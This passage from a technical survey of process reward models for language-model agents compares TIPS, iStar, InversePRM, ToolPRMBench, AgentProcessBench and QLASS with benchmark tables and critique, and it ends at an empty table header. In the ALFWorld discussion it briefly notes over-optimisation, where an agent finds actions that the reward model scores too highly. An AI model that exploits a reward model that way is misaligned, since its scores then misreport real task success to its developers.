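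| HotpotQA | First-error accuracy | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| GAIA | First-error accuracy | 33.6 | 41.2 |
| BFCL | First-error accuracy | 37.2 | 43.6 |
| τ²-bench | First-error accuracy | 43.6 | 50.4 |

Each of the four task sets has 250 trajectories, so the gain on HotpotQA amounts to two trajectories. Qwen3-8B gained 17.2 points on GAIA but lost 3.2 on HotpotQA. For comparison, Gemini 3 Flash, the best model Fan and colleagues tested when they introduced the benchmark, averaged 65.8 with prompting alone.

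TIPS's gains of 24.9 points on math and 5.4 on agent tasks are not directly comparable because they use different measures. The agent result is first-error accuracy, the share of all trajectories in which the judge names exactly the right step or correctly reports no error. The math result is F1, the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and correct solutions. If training takes a judge from 95% accuracy on correct solutions and 45% on flawed ones to 85% on both, its F1 rises by 24 points, from 61 to 85, but its plain accuracy on an even mix rises by only 15, from 70 to 85.

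The results show that TIPS helps in both settings, but because the training data also differed, they don't show how much less it helps with agents. Computing the same measure on both benchmarks would make the comparison fairer.

### Do correct steps lead to success?

Fan, Cong and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a weaker connection between steps and results. An agent can fail without taking any clearly wrong step, because it leaves out an action, gathers too little evidence or explores without making progress. Suppose an agent has to move a customer's flight and add a bag, but the conversation ends after it correctly moves the flight. A judge can predict the failure from the missing bag without finding fault with any step the agent took.

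Agents also succeed despite wrong steps. In Fan and colleagues' data, successful τ²-bench attempts contain about one incorrect step each on average.

Hard math has this problem too. Knowing whether a solution contains an error still leaves roughly 0.11 bits of uncertainty about the final answer for GSM8K, 0.37 for MATH and 0.70 for Omni-MATH, based on the counts that Zheng and colleagues give for ProcessBench. These are upper limits on the last term of the bound for these solutions, since the full step labels would reduce the uncertainty further.

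The limit for MATH is close to the 0.40 in the agent-like example, and the TIPS judge learned from solutions to MATH problems. On Omni-MATH the bound may guarantee nothing, yet the thinking model's F1 there rose from 59.4 to 80.0. A weak connection between steps and results is a plausible reason for the smaller gains on agents, but probably not the only one. Agent trajectories are often longer than math solutions, and people don't always agree on which agent steps are wrong.

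Some methods for math depend on this connection even more directly. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, assume that a solution is correct if and only if every step is. Their PRM predicts, for each step *t*, the probability *p*ₜ that the solution contains an error by that point. Training combines these into one prediction for the whole solution and compares it with the result:

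$$\hat{p}=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Steps with a high error probability get more weight, especially when α is small. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and α = 0.2, the combined prediction is 0.87, compared with 0.37 for a plain average. Taking the highest probability instead did not work, because the PRM then made useful predictions only at the last step and became an outcome model.

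This objective would push the PRM to mark an error in the trajectory of the agent that never added the bag, even though every step in it was correct. It would also push the PRM to score a mistake as correct if the agent later recovered, although Jia and colleagues describe an adjustment for self-correcting solutions.

### Step rewards from pairs of attempts

Another approach, from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), uses no verdicts on steps. It compares two language models, one trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones and a reference model. A solution's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two models give its text. Because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, this logarithm is a sum with one term for each part. That term is the part's score, so scoring parts takes no further training. Extra training on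 Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the method.

These scores are a poor way to locate errors in math. When Fan, Cong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on 197,000 solutions, it reached an F1 of only 41.5 on ProcessBench. The scores may still be useful as rewards in reinforcement learning, where they only have to be higher for better actions on average.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapt the idea to agents in a method called iStar. The reward for the agent's turn *a*ₜ is

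$$r_t=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}$$

Here *x* is the task, *o*₁:ₜ is what the agent has observed so far, π_φ is the PRM (itself a language model), π_old is the latest saved copy of the agent, and β is 0.05. If the PRM assigns a turn twice the probability that π_old does, the reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035, and if it assigns half the probability, the reward is about −0.035.

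The PRM learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other. Its loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\sum_t r_t^{+}-\sum_t r_t^{-}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the plus and minus signs mark the better and worse attempts. This is a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models on comparisons.

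The loss depends only on each attempt's total reward, so it stays the same if some reward moves from one turn to another within an attempt. This means a single pair cannot show which turn mattered, and the PRM has to learn this from many pairs. In WebShop, training lowers the reward for choosing the wrong colour because that mistake appears mostly in bad attempts. A sensible first search appears in both good and bad attempts, so the effects on its reward largely cancel out.

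After updating the PRM, iStar trains the agent on the sum of two advantages. One compares the attempt's result with those of the other attempts at the task, as in ordinary GRPO. The other, the step advantage, compares the turn's reward with the rewards of all turns in those attempts. If a failed attempt has an advantage of −1 and one of its turns has a step advantage of +1.5, the total for that turn is +0.5, so training makes that turn more likely even though the attempt failed.

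Liu, Wang and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box permanently stuck. The table gives the mean success rate, in percent, and its spread over three training runs. RLOO is an algorithm similar to GRPO. PRIME rewards each word-sized piece of text separately, and GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took in the same state.

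| Training method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | not applicable |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

The improvement over plain RLOO is clear in both environments, but the lead over GiGPO in WebShop is smaller than the variation between runs. iStar is also sensitive to how much weight the step advantage gets. In single WebShop runs, the success rate was 89.1% with equal weights, 79.7% when the step weight was halved and 78.1% when it was doubled. RLOO without step rewards reached 76.6%.

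VisualSokoban has its own step rewards, which give a point for pushing a box onto a target and take one away for pushing it off. In a single run, using these rewards gave 87.5% success, compared with 93.0% for iStar's rewards. A hand-written rule like this can reward a push that blocks the next box, while iStar's PRM can learn from failed attempts that such a push is bad.

The method needs only a ranking of attempts, so it also works where no program can check the result. In SOTOPIA, two language models act out social situations such as negotiations, and GPT-4o scores from 0 to 10 how well each achieves its goal. On the hard scenarios, iStar raised a Llama agent's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, although Liu, Wang and colleagues describe them as 14% and 48%.

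### Learning from demonstrations

Step rewards can be learned from records of someone doing the task well, even when there is no reliable score for an attempt. Choudhury's InversePRM does this through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards that would explain an expert's behaviour. The credit assignment survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes an earlier agent method, StepAgent (2024), that also infers step rewards from an expert.

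InversePRM treats the expert's steps as positive examples and the agent's own steps as negative ones. But a PRM that simply classified steps as expert or not would say nothing about where they lead. Choudhury therefore trains it on the difference

$$Q(s,a)-\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the action the current agent would take there, and γ is a discount on future reward. *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) counts only the reward that comes after this action, so the difference is the reward for the action itself. Training makes this difference high for the expert's steps and low for the agent's. The agent then learns to choose actions with a high *Q*, makes new attempts, and these join the negative examples for the next round.

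In ALFWorld, Choudhury used 10,000 demonstrations from an 8-billion-parameter expert that succeeded on 91.0% of the test tasks. A 3-billion-parameter agent improved from 64.9% to 82.8% after one round of InversePRM and to 86.6% after two. An agent trained to imitate the same demonstrations reached only 63.4%. Choudhury argues that the imitator did worse because it had not learned how to recover after leaving the expert's path, while InversePRM trains the agent in the environment, where it encounters its own mistakes.

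Choudhury's other PRM, which learns from results instead of demonstrations, reached 73.9% after one round and 85.8% after two, using 70,000 attempts. The demonstrations therefore gave a much faster start, but the difference after two rounds is about one task out of fewer than 140.

Demonstrations, like the reference trajectories in human labelling, penalise valid routes that the expert did not take. When the agent takes the same step as the expert, the positive and negative examples roughly cancel out, so the PRM gets less training signal as the agent becomes more like the expert. The method may bring a weak agent close to the expert's level, but it does little to encourage the agent to look for a better route.

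## Can a model trained on math steps judge agent steps?

A developer could apply a PRM trained on math to an agent's steps unchanged, which works only if what the model learned from math also applies to those steps. The developer could also use the same training method to train a new PRM on labelled agent steps, or prompt a strong general language model to judge the steps, relying on its general reasoning ability instead of special training. Success with one of these approaches is weak evidence that the others will work.

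### Math models on tool calls

ToolPRMBench is the most direct test of unchanged math models. A model has to pick the right one of two possible actions at one point in a task, so guessing gives 50%. Li and colleagues tested 17 models this way. The pairs come from BFCL, ToolSandbox and two other tool-use benchmarks, GTA and ToolTalk. The table shows the percentage of right choices for some of the models, and the average gives all four benchmarks equal weight.

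| Model | Listed as | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math PRM | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| Llemma-7b-prm | Math PRM | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | Math PRM | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Web-Shepherd | Web PRM | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | General model | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
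| Qwen3-8B | General model | 66.1 | 68.6 | 35.2 | 45.0 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5 | General model | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO (4B) | Tool-use PRM | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

Over the 445 test pairs, the average score from random guessing would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so none of the three math models is clearly better than guessing. But they are not simply guessing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B picks the right action in 29.7% of the GTA pairs and 69.4% of the ToolTalk pairs, and both figures are too far from 50% to be chance. Perhaps it gives higher scores to actions with some feature that right actions tend to have in one benchmark and wrong actions in the other. If unusable answers counted as wrong, they could explain the low score but not the high one.

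It is also unclear how the math models were tested. A math PRM scores each step, so the natural method would be to score the two actions separately, after the same history, and pick the one with the higher score. Li and colleagues' standard prompt instead shows both actions together and requires a written justification and a choice. Unlike a general language model, a PRM that outputs only scores cannot answer this prompt, and Li and colleagues do not explain how they queried such models. The prompt also does not require the checklist of subgoals that Web-Shepherd normally uses. Some of the test scores may therefore be low because of the prompt format.

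One of the three math models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is probably not a PRM. The technical report that Li and colleagues cite for it describes a family of models that solve math problems. Zhang and colleagues developed a PRM from this family, called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026), a paper on checking scientific reasoning, lists the two models as separate baselines.

That leaves two math PRMs, both with about 7 billion parameters. General models of similar size do about as badly, so the PRMs' poor results may be due as much to their size as to their training. A cleaner test would compare each PRM with the model it started from.

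### When the error is in the state

The file-copying case from ToolPRMBench shows a kind of error that math training may not prepare a PRM to catch. The wrong action is a copy command with full file paths. It follows from the request and contains no false statement, but it fails because this command accepts only files in the current folder.

Even a command with bare file names would work in one folder and fail in another. A judge that only checks whether the command follows from the request will miss this error. To catch it, the judge has to combine the tool's description with a record of which folder the agent is in.

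Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, tested whether math PRMs can keep track of state in this way. They used planning problems written in PDDL, a formal language that specifies when each action is possible and what it changes. One example is moving stacked blocks into a given arrangement. A planning program can label each action exactly:

| Label | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
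| 0 | The action is impossible in the current state |
| 0.25 | It makes the goal unreachable |
| 0.5 | The best plan from there has to return to an earlier state |
| 0.75 | It is possible but not part of any best plan |
| 1 | It is part of a best plan |

This scale distinguishes an irreversible mistake from a detour, which a right-or-wrong label does not. Pisano and Navigli generated about a million labelled steps from 11 types of problem, translated them into English and added them to the training data of several math PRMs. They kept one type, Rooms, out of training. The table shows F1 for finding the first wrong step.

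| PRM | Planning problems | Rooms | ProcessBench (math) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 44.0 | 17.3 | 73.5 |
| With planning data | 92.1 | 90.3 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct trained on PRM800K | 54.6 | 25.7 | 60.6 |
| With planning data | 90.8 | 80.7 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on PRM800K | 50.2 | 63.7 | 46.9 |
| With planning data | 94.5 | 79.1 | 49.3 |

In Rooms, the unchanged Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted every correct plan but located the first error in only 9.5% of the flawed ones. After training on other planning problems, it located 83.1% and was still as good at math. Math PRMs can evidently learn to check preconditions, but training on math steps alone does not reliably teach them to. The Llama model was the worst of the three at math but, before training on planning problems, by far the best at Rooms, so how well a model judges math is a poor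 predictor of how well it judges plans.

These problems are easier than most agent tasks because the text contains all the rules and nothing has to be executed. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning the wording, since the English sentences follow fixed templates. The planning data helped much less on ordinary written solutions in biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic, where Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's average F1 rose only from 28.2 to 31.8, compared with about 56 on math problems in the same benchmark.

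### From math to code

Math PRMs do better on programming problems. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one PRM on math solutions and another on code solutions, both starting from Qwen2.5-72B. The math labels came from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, filtered by agreement between language models. Each PRM then chose among several programs written for the same problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four code benchmarks. The paper reports each benchmark separately.

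| Model writing the programs | Single attempt | Majority vote | Math PRM | Code PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The math PRM outperformed the code PRM in eight of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, tied in two and did worse in two. When the 7B model wrote the programs for LiveCodeBench, the math PRM raised the share of solved problems from 14.2% to 22.6%, compared with 18.7% for the code PRM.

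This is good evidence that a PRM trained on math can judge code, but not that it learned to do so from the math labels. A 72-billion-parameter model has already learned a lot about programming before PRM training, and Chen and colleagues did not test it as a judge without that training. The code labels also came from a language model, so the code PRM may be a weak baseline.

More importantly for agents, the model writes each program as a single answer to a written problem, without running code, reading error messages and trying again. Its steps are lines of reasoning, much as in math.

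### Code that an agent runs

A data-analysis agent also writes code, but it runs each piece and reads the output before writing the next. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested math PRMs on such agents. The test avoids two of the problems with ToolPRMBench because it includes the actual Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models and has each PRM score the steps of whole attempts. Qwen3-235B made the attempts, and each PRM picked one per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis questions.

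| Method of choosing | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 34.7 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 31.6 | 31.6 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.6 | 26.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| ThinkPRM (14B) | 33.1 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| GenPRM (32B) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 34.2 |

All five PRMs did worse than a majority vote at every number of attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B got worse as the number of attempts grew. Random choice would do equally well on average with 4 attempts or 16, so this PRM must tend to score wrong attempts above correct ones. ThinkPRM and GenPRM, which write out their reasoning before scoring, did not decline overall. The 72B model did no better overall than Math-Shepherd, which is about a tenth of its size, so size alone does not solve the problem.

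Qiu and colleagues found that the PRMs made two kinds of mistake. The first is penalising useful exploration. In one attempt, the agent got an error when it tried to look at a dataset because it had guessed a field name wrong. Such an error is easy to fix and shows the agent how the data is organised. The PRMs often gave steps like this low scores even when the attempt ended with the right answer. In math, a false line is simply an error, so training on math is unlikely to teach a PRM that a failed guess can be useful.

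The second is to miss what Qiu and colleagues call silent errors, where code runs normally but produces the wrong result. In another attempt, the agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map and saved the image. The program confirmed the file was saved, but the zone was missing from the picture. A PRM scored the step as correct. Unlike the file-copying error, this one may be impossible to catch by reading the text without opening the image.

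Qiu and colleagues therefore built a PRM that can run code and inspect files itself, which helped slightly. With 16 attempts, a version that only reasoned about the text reached 38.9%, one that could also run code over several turns reached 39.8%, and the full model, which also gives partial credit for correctable errors, reached 40.9%. The text-only version was already almost 10 points above the 72B math PRM, so most of the full model's lead over the math PRM must have another cause, perhaps the training data or the base model.

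### General models as judges

The large general models did much better than the math PRMs on ToolPRMBench. AgentProcessBench, which has human labels for every step, shows their abilities more fully. Fan and colleagues prompted 20 general models, none of them a math PRM, to label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect.

| Judge | Step accuracy (%) | First-error accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
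| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4 | 42.1 |

Step accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. About 63% of the benchmark's steps are labeled correct, so a judge that marked every step correct would get that score. Eight of the eleven Qwen3 and Llama models scored lower. Gemini scored well above it, at 81.6%, but still got the first error wrong in about a third of the attempts. Stronger models have come out since, so higher scores are probably possible now.

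Judges err mostly by marking too many steps as correct. Fan and colleagues found this in both models they examined closely, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The tendency was stronger in the Qwen model and was the main reason for its lower accuracy.

Neutral steps were the hardest for both models, which most often mislabeled them as correct. A search that returns little may waste time or rule out an alternative, and often only later steps show which. Judges also missed small factual errors and rule violations in long messages, and sometimes invented rules that made correct steps look wrong.

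Errors are harder to locate in longer attempts. On the longest quarter of the attempts, first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points, depending on the model, while step accuracy fell by 4 to 13. Judges are therefore least reliable on long tasks, where people hope step scores will be most useful.

Fan and colleagues also asked the judges whether each attempt had succeeded. Across the 20 models, accuracy in judging steps correlated with accuracy in judging results at 0.81. This fits the idea that both depend on general ability, but most abilities correlate across models that range from 3 billion parameters to the largest commercial systems. Some Llama and Qwen models had similar accuracy on results, about 57%, but differed noticeably on steps.

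More reasoning usually helped. Letting Qwen3-8B think before answering raised its step accuracy by 6.1 points. GPT-5.2 was an exception. Its chat version beat its thinking version by 6.7 points on BFCL and 5.2 on τ²-bench, though it was slightly behind on HotpotQA and GAIA. Fan and colleagues suspect that the chat version's training for conversation helped with multi-turn tasks. If so, judging agent steps takes more than the kind of reasoning that solves hard math problems.

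### Training on agent steps

A small model trained for the task has the best average on ToolPRMBench. Li and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B and trained three versions on 542 pairs of actions. ToolPRM-Base learned to name the right action directly, while ToolPRM-CoT learned to write a justification first by imitating a larger model. ToolPRM-GRPO wrote several justifications and choices for each pair, and reinforcement learning rewarded the right choices.

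All 542 training pairs came from BFCL and ToolSandbox, which also supply 241 of the 445 test pairs and account for half of the average. Li and colleagues kept pairs from the same user instruction on one side of the split, but the training and test pairs from these benchmarks still involve similar tools and types of error. GTA and ToolTalk are therefore a better test of whether the training carries over to new tasks. The table gives one average for BFCL and ToolSandbox and another for GTA and ToolTalk.

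| Model | BFCL and ToolSandbox (%) | GTA and ToolTalk (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| ToolPRM-Base | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 70.4 | 56.0 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 63.9 | 84.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 58.0 | 92.3 |

Of the three, ToolPRM-Base is the closest to the usual method for math PRMs, which is to train a model directly on labels. It improved on the benchmarks it trained on but became worse on the other two, perhaps because its dataset was tiny. PRM800K has well over a thousand times as many labels. ToolPRM-GRPO improved on those other two benchmarks, so it learned something more general about tool use.

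ToolPRM-GRPO's lead over GPT-5 is less impressive because it comes entirely from BFCL. Without BFCL, GPT-5 would average 84.5% and ToolPRM-GRPO 76.0%. Training on BFCL may have taught the small model real rules of that environment, such as how its copy command works. The model may also have learned patterns in how Li and colleagues produced the labels, which would be useless elsewhere. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku also had an advantage, because they helped select the pairs.

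Fan and colleagues also improved a judge by training it on agent steps. They used GRPO on 800 of their labelled attempts, with step accuracy as the reward, and the judge's accuracy on the remaining 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. The benchmark has five attempts at each task, so training may have included many of the test tasks if the split was by attempt rather than by task.

Training a new PRM on agent steps is therefore more promising than reusing a math PRM unchanged, even though standard supervised training generalised poorly in Li and colleagues' test.

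## Do step scores help an agent search or choose among attempts?

An agent can use a PRM during a task in several ways, each with different requirements for the environment. It can make several complete attempts and keep the one with the highest score, which requires a fresh start for each attempt. It can write several candidate actions at each turn, score them and carry out only the best. This requires only one run, and the agent has no rejected actions to undo because it never carries them out. It can also use beam or tree search, which branches from the best unfinished attempts and therefore requires copies of the environment partway through a task.

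In math, all of these take little work. An unfinished solution is only text, so a program can copy it easily and continue it without waiting for an environment to respond. The table shows the work required for a ten-turn agent task if the PRM scores each action before the agent carries it out.

| Procedure | Actions written | Actions carried out | Scores computed | Requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
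| One attempt | 10 | 10 | 0 | One run |
| Best of 8 attempts | 80 | 80 | 8 | 8 fresh starts |
| Best of 8 actions at each turn | 80 | 10 | 80 | One run |
| Beam search, keeping 8 and writing 8 from each | 640 | 80 | 640 | Copies of the state |
| Best of 64 attempts | 640 | 640 | 64 | 64 fresh starts |

An agent can easily restart a task in a simulator, but not with a real customer. An airline's agent cannot book a flight eight times and then choose which booking counts. A programming agent can make eight attempts at a task because it can work in separate copies of the code and submit only one patch.

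Choudhury considers beam search impractical for agents because they cannot list the states that an action might lead to. A simulator avoids this problem by producing a response for each branch. But if the responses are random, the search will favour branches where a simulated customer happened to be helpful, and a real customer may answer differently.

### Choosing among finished attempts

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and a scorer ranks a successful attempt above a failed one with probability *a*. If the agent makes two independent attempts and keeps the one with the higher score, its chance of success changes by

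$$p^2+2p(1-p)a-p=p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

With *p* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.8, the gain is 15 percentage points. With *a* = 0.4, the agent loses 5 points and would do better to make only one attempt. The gain or loss is small when the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

When Li and colleagues used models from ToolPRMBench to choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL, the models that were better at telling right actions from wrong ones in the benchmark's pairs also produced larger gains. Models with less than 50% accuracy on the pairs often made the agent do worse than it did without them. Web-Shepherd, the PRM that scores web actions against a checklist, picked the right action in only 37.5% of the BFCL pairs, so it is risky to use for tool calls even if it works well on websites.

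A good scorer also has to beat simpler ways of choosing. Fan and colleagues had general language models choose among eight attempts per task on a set of GAIA tasks. Each model judged every step and predicted whether the attempt had succeeded. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved under four rules. "Result" takes the first attempt that the model considers successful. "Both" keeps all such attempts and ranks them by their step labels. The last two rules use only step labels.

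| Judge | Result | Both | Number of correct steps | Share of correct steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 43.4 | 41.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9 | 50.9 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6 | 58.5 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

Taking the most common answer, which requires no judge, solved 49.1% of tasks, while choosing with a perfect judge would have solved 77.4%. All these percentages are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, where each task would be worth about 1.9 points, so small differences mean little.

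For the DeepSeek and Gemini judges, choosing an attempt by step labels alone worked worse than choosing by the predicted result, and counting correct steps was the worst rule. Counting favours long attempts, and in AgentProcessBench, failed GAIA attempts average 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0. By the human labels, about 2.1 steps are correct in a failed attempt and 3.2 in a successful one, so an accurate count would still favour success. But judges tend to be too lenient. If a judge marked 60% of the steps in failed attempts as correct, it would count about 4.7 correct steps per failed attempt, and the rule would favour failures.

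Combining step labels with the predicted result beat the predicted result alone for every judge, by 1.9 to 15 points. This is the best evidence in the experiment that step labels help. However, the "Result" rule takes the first acceptable attempt, so almost any sensible way of choosing among the acceptable attempts might have improved on it. A majority vote among them would have been a fairer comparison. Even with both kinds of label, only three of the five judges beat the plain majority vote, one of them by a single task.

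The gain also depends on whether the judges mark later steps wrong for building on an earlier error. With the combined rule, the thinking version of DeepSeek fell from 64.2% to 50.9% when it judged each step independently instead. Gemini fell from 58.5% to 52.8%, while the plain version of DeepSeek rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Perhaps marking the later steps wrong helps because an early mistake then lowers the score of the whole attempt, so the step labels come closer to predicting the result.

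Majority voting works on GAIA because the answers are short and easy to compare. Two correct software patches rarely have the same text, so majority voting is a weaker alternative to a reward model for choosing among patches.

### A trained scorer on nine kinds of task

Xia and colleagues tested a PRM trained on values from search trees. An 8-billion-parameter agent that always took its most likely action averaged 52.7 over nine task sets, on a scale where 100 means every task completed. When the agent made five attempts and the PRM chose one, the average rose to 61.5. Choosing with implicit step rewards, which compare the probabilities that two language models give an action, gave 54.7. Choosing with an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge gave 52.1, no better than a single attempt.

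The PRM's effect varied widely between tasks. Adding it raised the score from 52.0 to 80.0 on a maze game and from 52.1 to 70.6 on BabyAI, but lowered it from 37.7 to 33.3 on a set of planning puzzles. The PRM relied mostly on the agent's actions. A version given neither the agent's reasoning nor the environment's responses still averaged 58.3, though it scored only 44.0 on the maze game, below the agent's 52.0 without the PRM.

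These results are little evidence of whether *step* labels helped, because the PRM gives one score to each finished attempt, which an outcome model can also do. The closest comparison is with the implicit rewards, which the model learned from final results alone. The implicit rewards did worse on average, but both methods raised ALFWorld success from 71.6% to 94.8% when the agent had first had supervised training on expert attempts.

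Xia and colleagues also tried their PRM on math and programming, the reverse of the transfer in the previous section. Using it to choose among five solutions changed accuracy from 81.1% to 79.1% on GSM8K, from 48.4% to 49.2% on a set of MATH problems, and from 13.3% to 13.9% on programming contests. They conclude that the PRM learned reasoning abilities that these tasks share with agent tasks, but choosing at random would probably have given similar results.

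### Choosing the next action

Small improvements in single actions can add up over a task. If an agent has to get 15 actions right in a row and gets each one right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 46% of attempts. At 97% per action, it succeeds in 63%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

Choudhury had an agent write 16 candidate responses at every turn in ALFWorld and carry out the one the PRM scored highest. He did this with the initial policy and after each of three rounds of training. The last column gives the gain as a number of games out of 134.

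| Policy | One action per turn (%) | Best of 16 actions (%) | Additional games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | 64.9 | 67.9 | 4 |
| After round 1 | 73.9 | 84.3 | 14 |
| After round 2 | 85.8 | 88.8 | 4 |
| After round 3 | 88.1 | 91.0 | 4 |

A difference of four games could easily be chance, but a difference of fourteen probably isn't. Choudhury attributes the later policies' small gains partly to their having little room to improve and partly to over-optimisation, where the agent finds actions that the PRM scores too highly. Neither explains why the initial policy gained so little when it had the most room to improve. Perhaps its 16 candidates seldom included a much better action.

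To get these gains, the agent wrote 16 times as much as the baseline, which wrote only one action per turn. The comparison therefore does not show whether the agent would have done better by writing the same amount as 16 complete attempts.

Lin and colleagues made such a comparison for QLASS, which also has the agent carry out the highest-scoring of several actions. The alternative was to make six complete attempts and keep the one with the highest *true* reward. No learned scorer could choose better among those attempts. Both methods had the same search budget. The table gives average rewards, multiplied by 100. SciWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments.

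| Tasks | One attempt | Best of 6 attempts, by true reward | QLASS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | 63.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| SciWorld, familiar cases | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.3 |
| SciWorld, new cases | 53.0 | 57.6 | 66.4 |
| ALFWorld, familiar cases | 60.0 | 62.1 | 77.9 |
| ALFWorld, new cases | 67.2 | 69.4 | 82.8 |

On WebShop, QLASS reached 70.3 with about 240,000 generated tokens per task, while the best of several attempts reached 68.4 with 400,000. These counts seem to include the text the agent writes but not the computation the PRM uses to score it.

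Choosing actions can beat always picking the best of several attempts because it can lead the agent into attempts it would rarely make by itself. In one ALFWorld example, the ordinary agent cooled a lettuce and put it on the countertop, then kept opening and closing the fridge until it ran out of steps. Making more attempts helps little if most of them end in the same loop.

This also means that the baseline may have been unusually weak. On the new ALFWorld cases, five additional attempts with a perfect judge gained only 2.2 points. Xia and colleagues' agent gained 23.2 points on ALFWorld from five attempts and a learned PRM. It reached 94.8%, well above the 82.8% they list for QLASS. These results suggest that QLASS's lead depends on how little the agent's attempts vary. They don't show that choosing among attempts is the better method, because the two agents started from different language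 models.

### Software agents whose state cannot be copied

Programming agents usually work in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) calls such an environment non-serializable, meaning that one cannot reliably save its state partway through a task and restore it later. Docker can save a running container, but it may lose shared memory and the connections between programs. Background programs can also come back with new ID numbers and no link to the program that started them.

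Replaying the earlier commands in a new container is slow if they include compiling code or running tests. It may also produce a different state, because programs can depend on the time, on outside systems or on the order in which the computer runs them. An earlier system, *SWE-Search* (2024), used tree search on software tasks by restoring only part of the state, such as changed files. Zainullina and colleagues expect this to fail when the unrestored parts matter, for example when a bug depends on the timing of two programs.

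They therefore tested the two methods that don't need to restore a state. Their scorer, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 80,000 attempts, estimated the probability of success after each action. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix a real problem in a software project. The table shows the percentage solved on 50 of these tasks.

| Procedure | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
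| --- | --- | --- |
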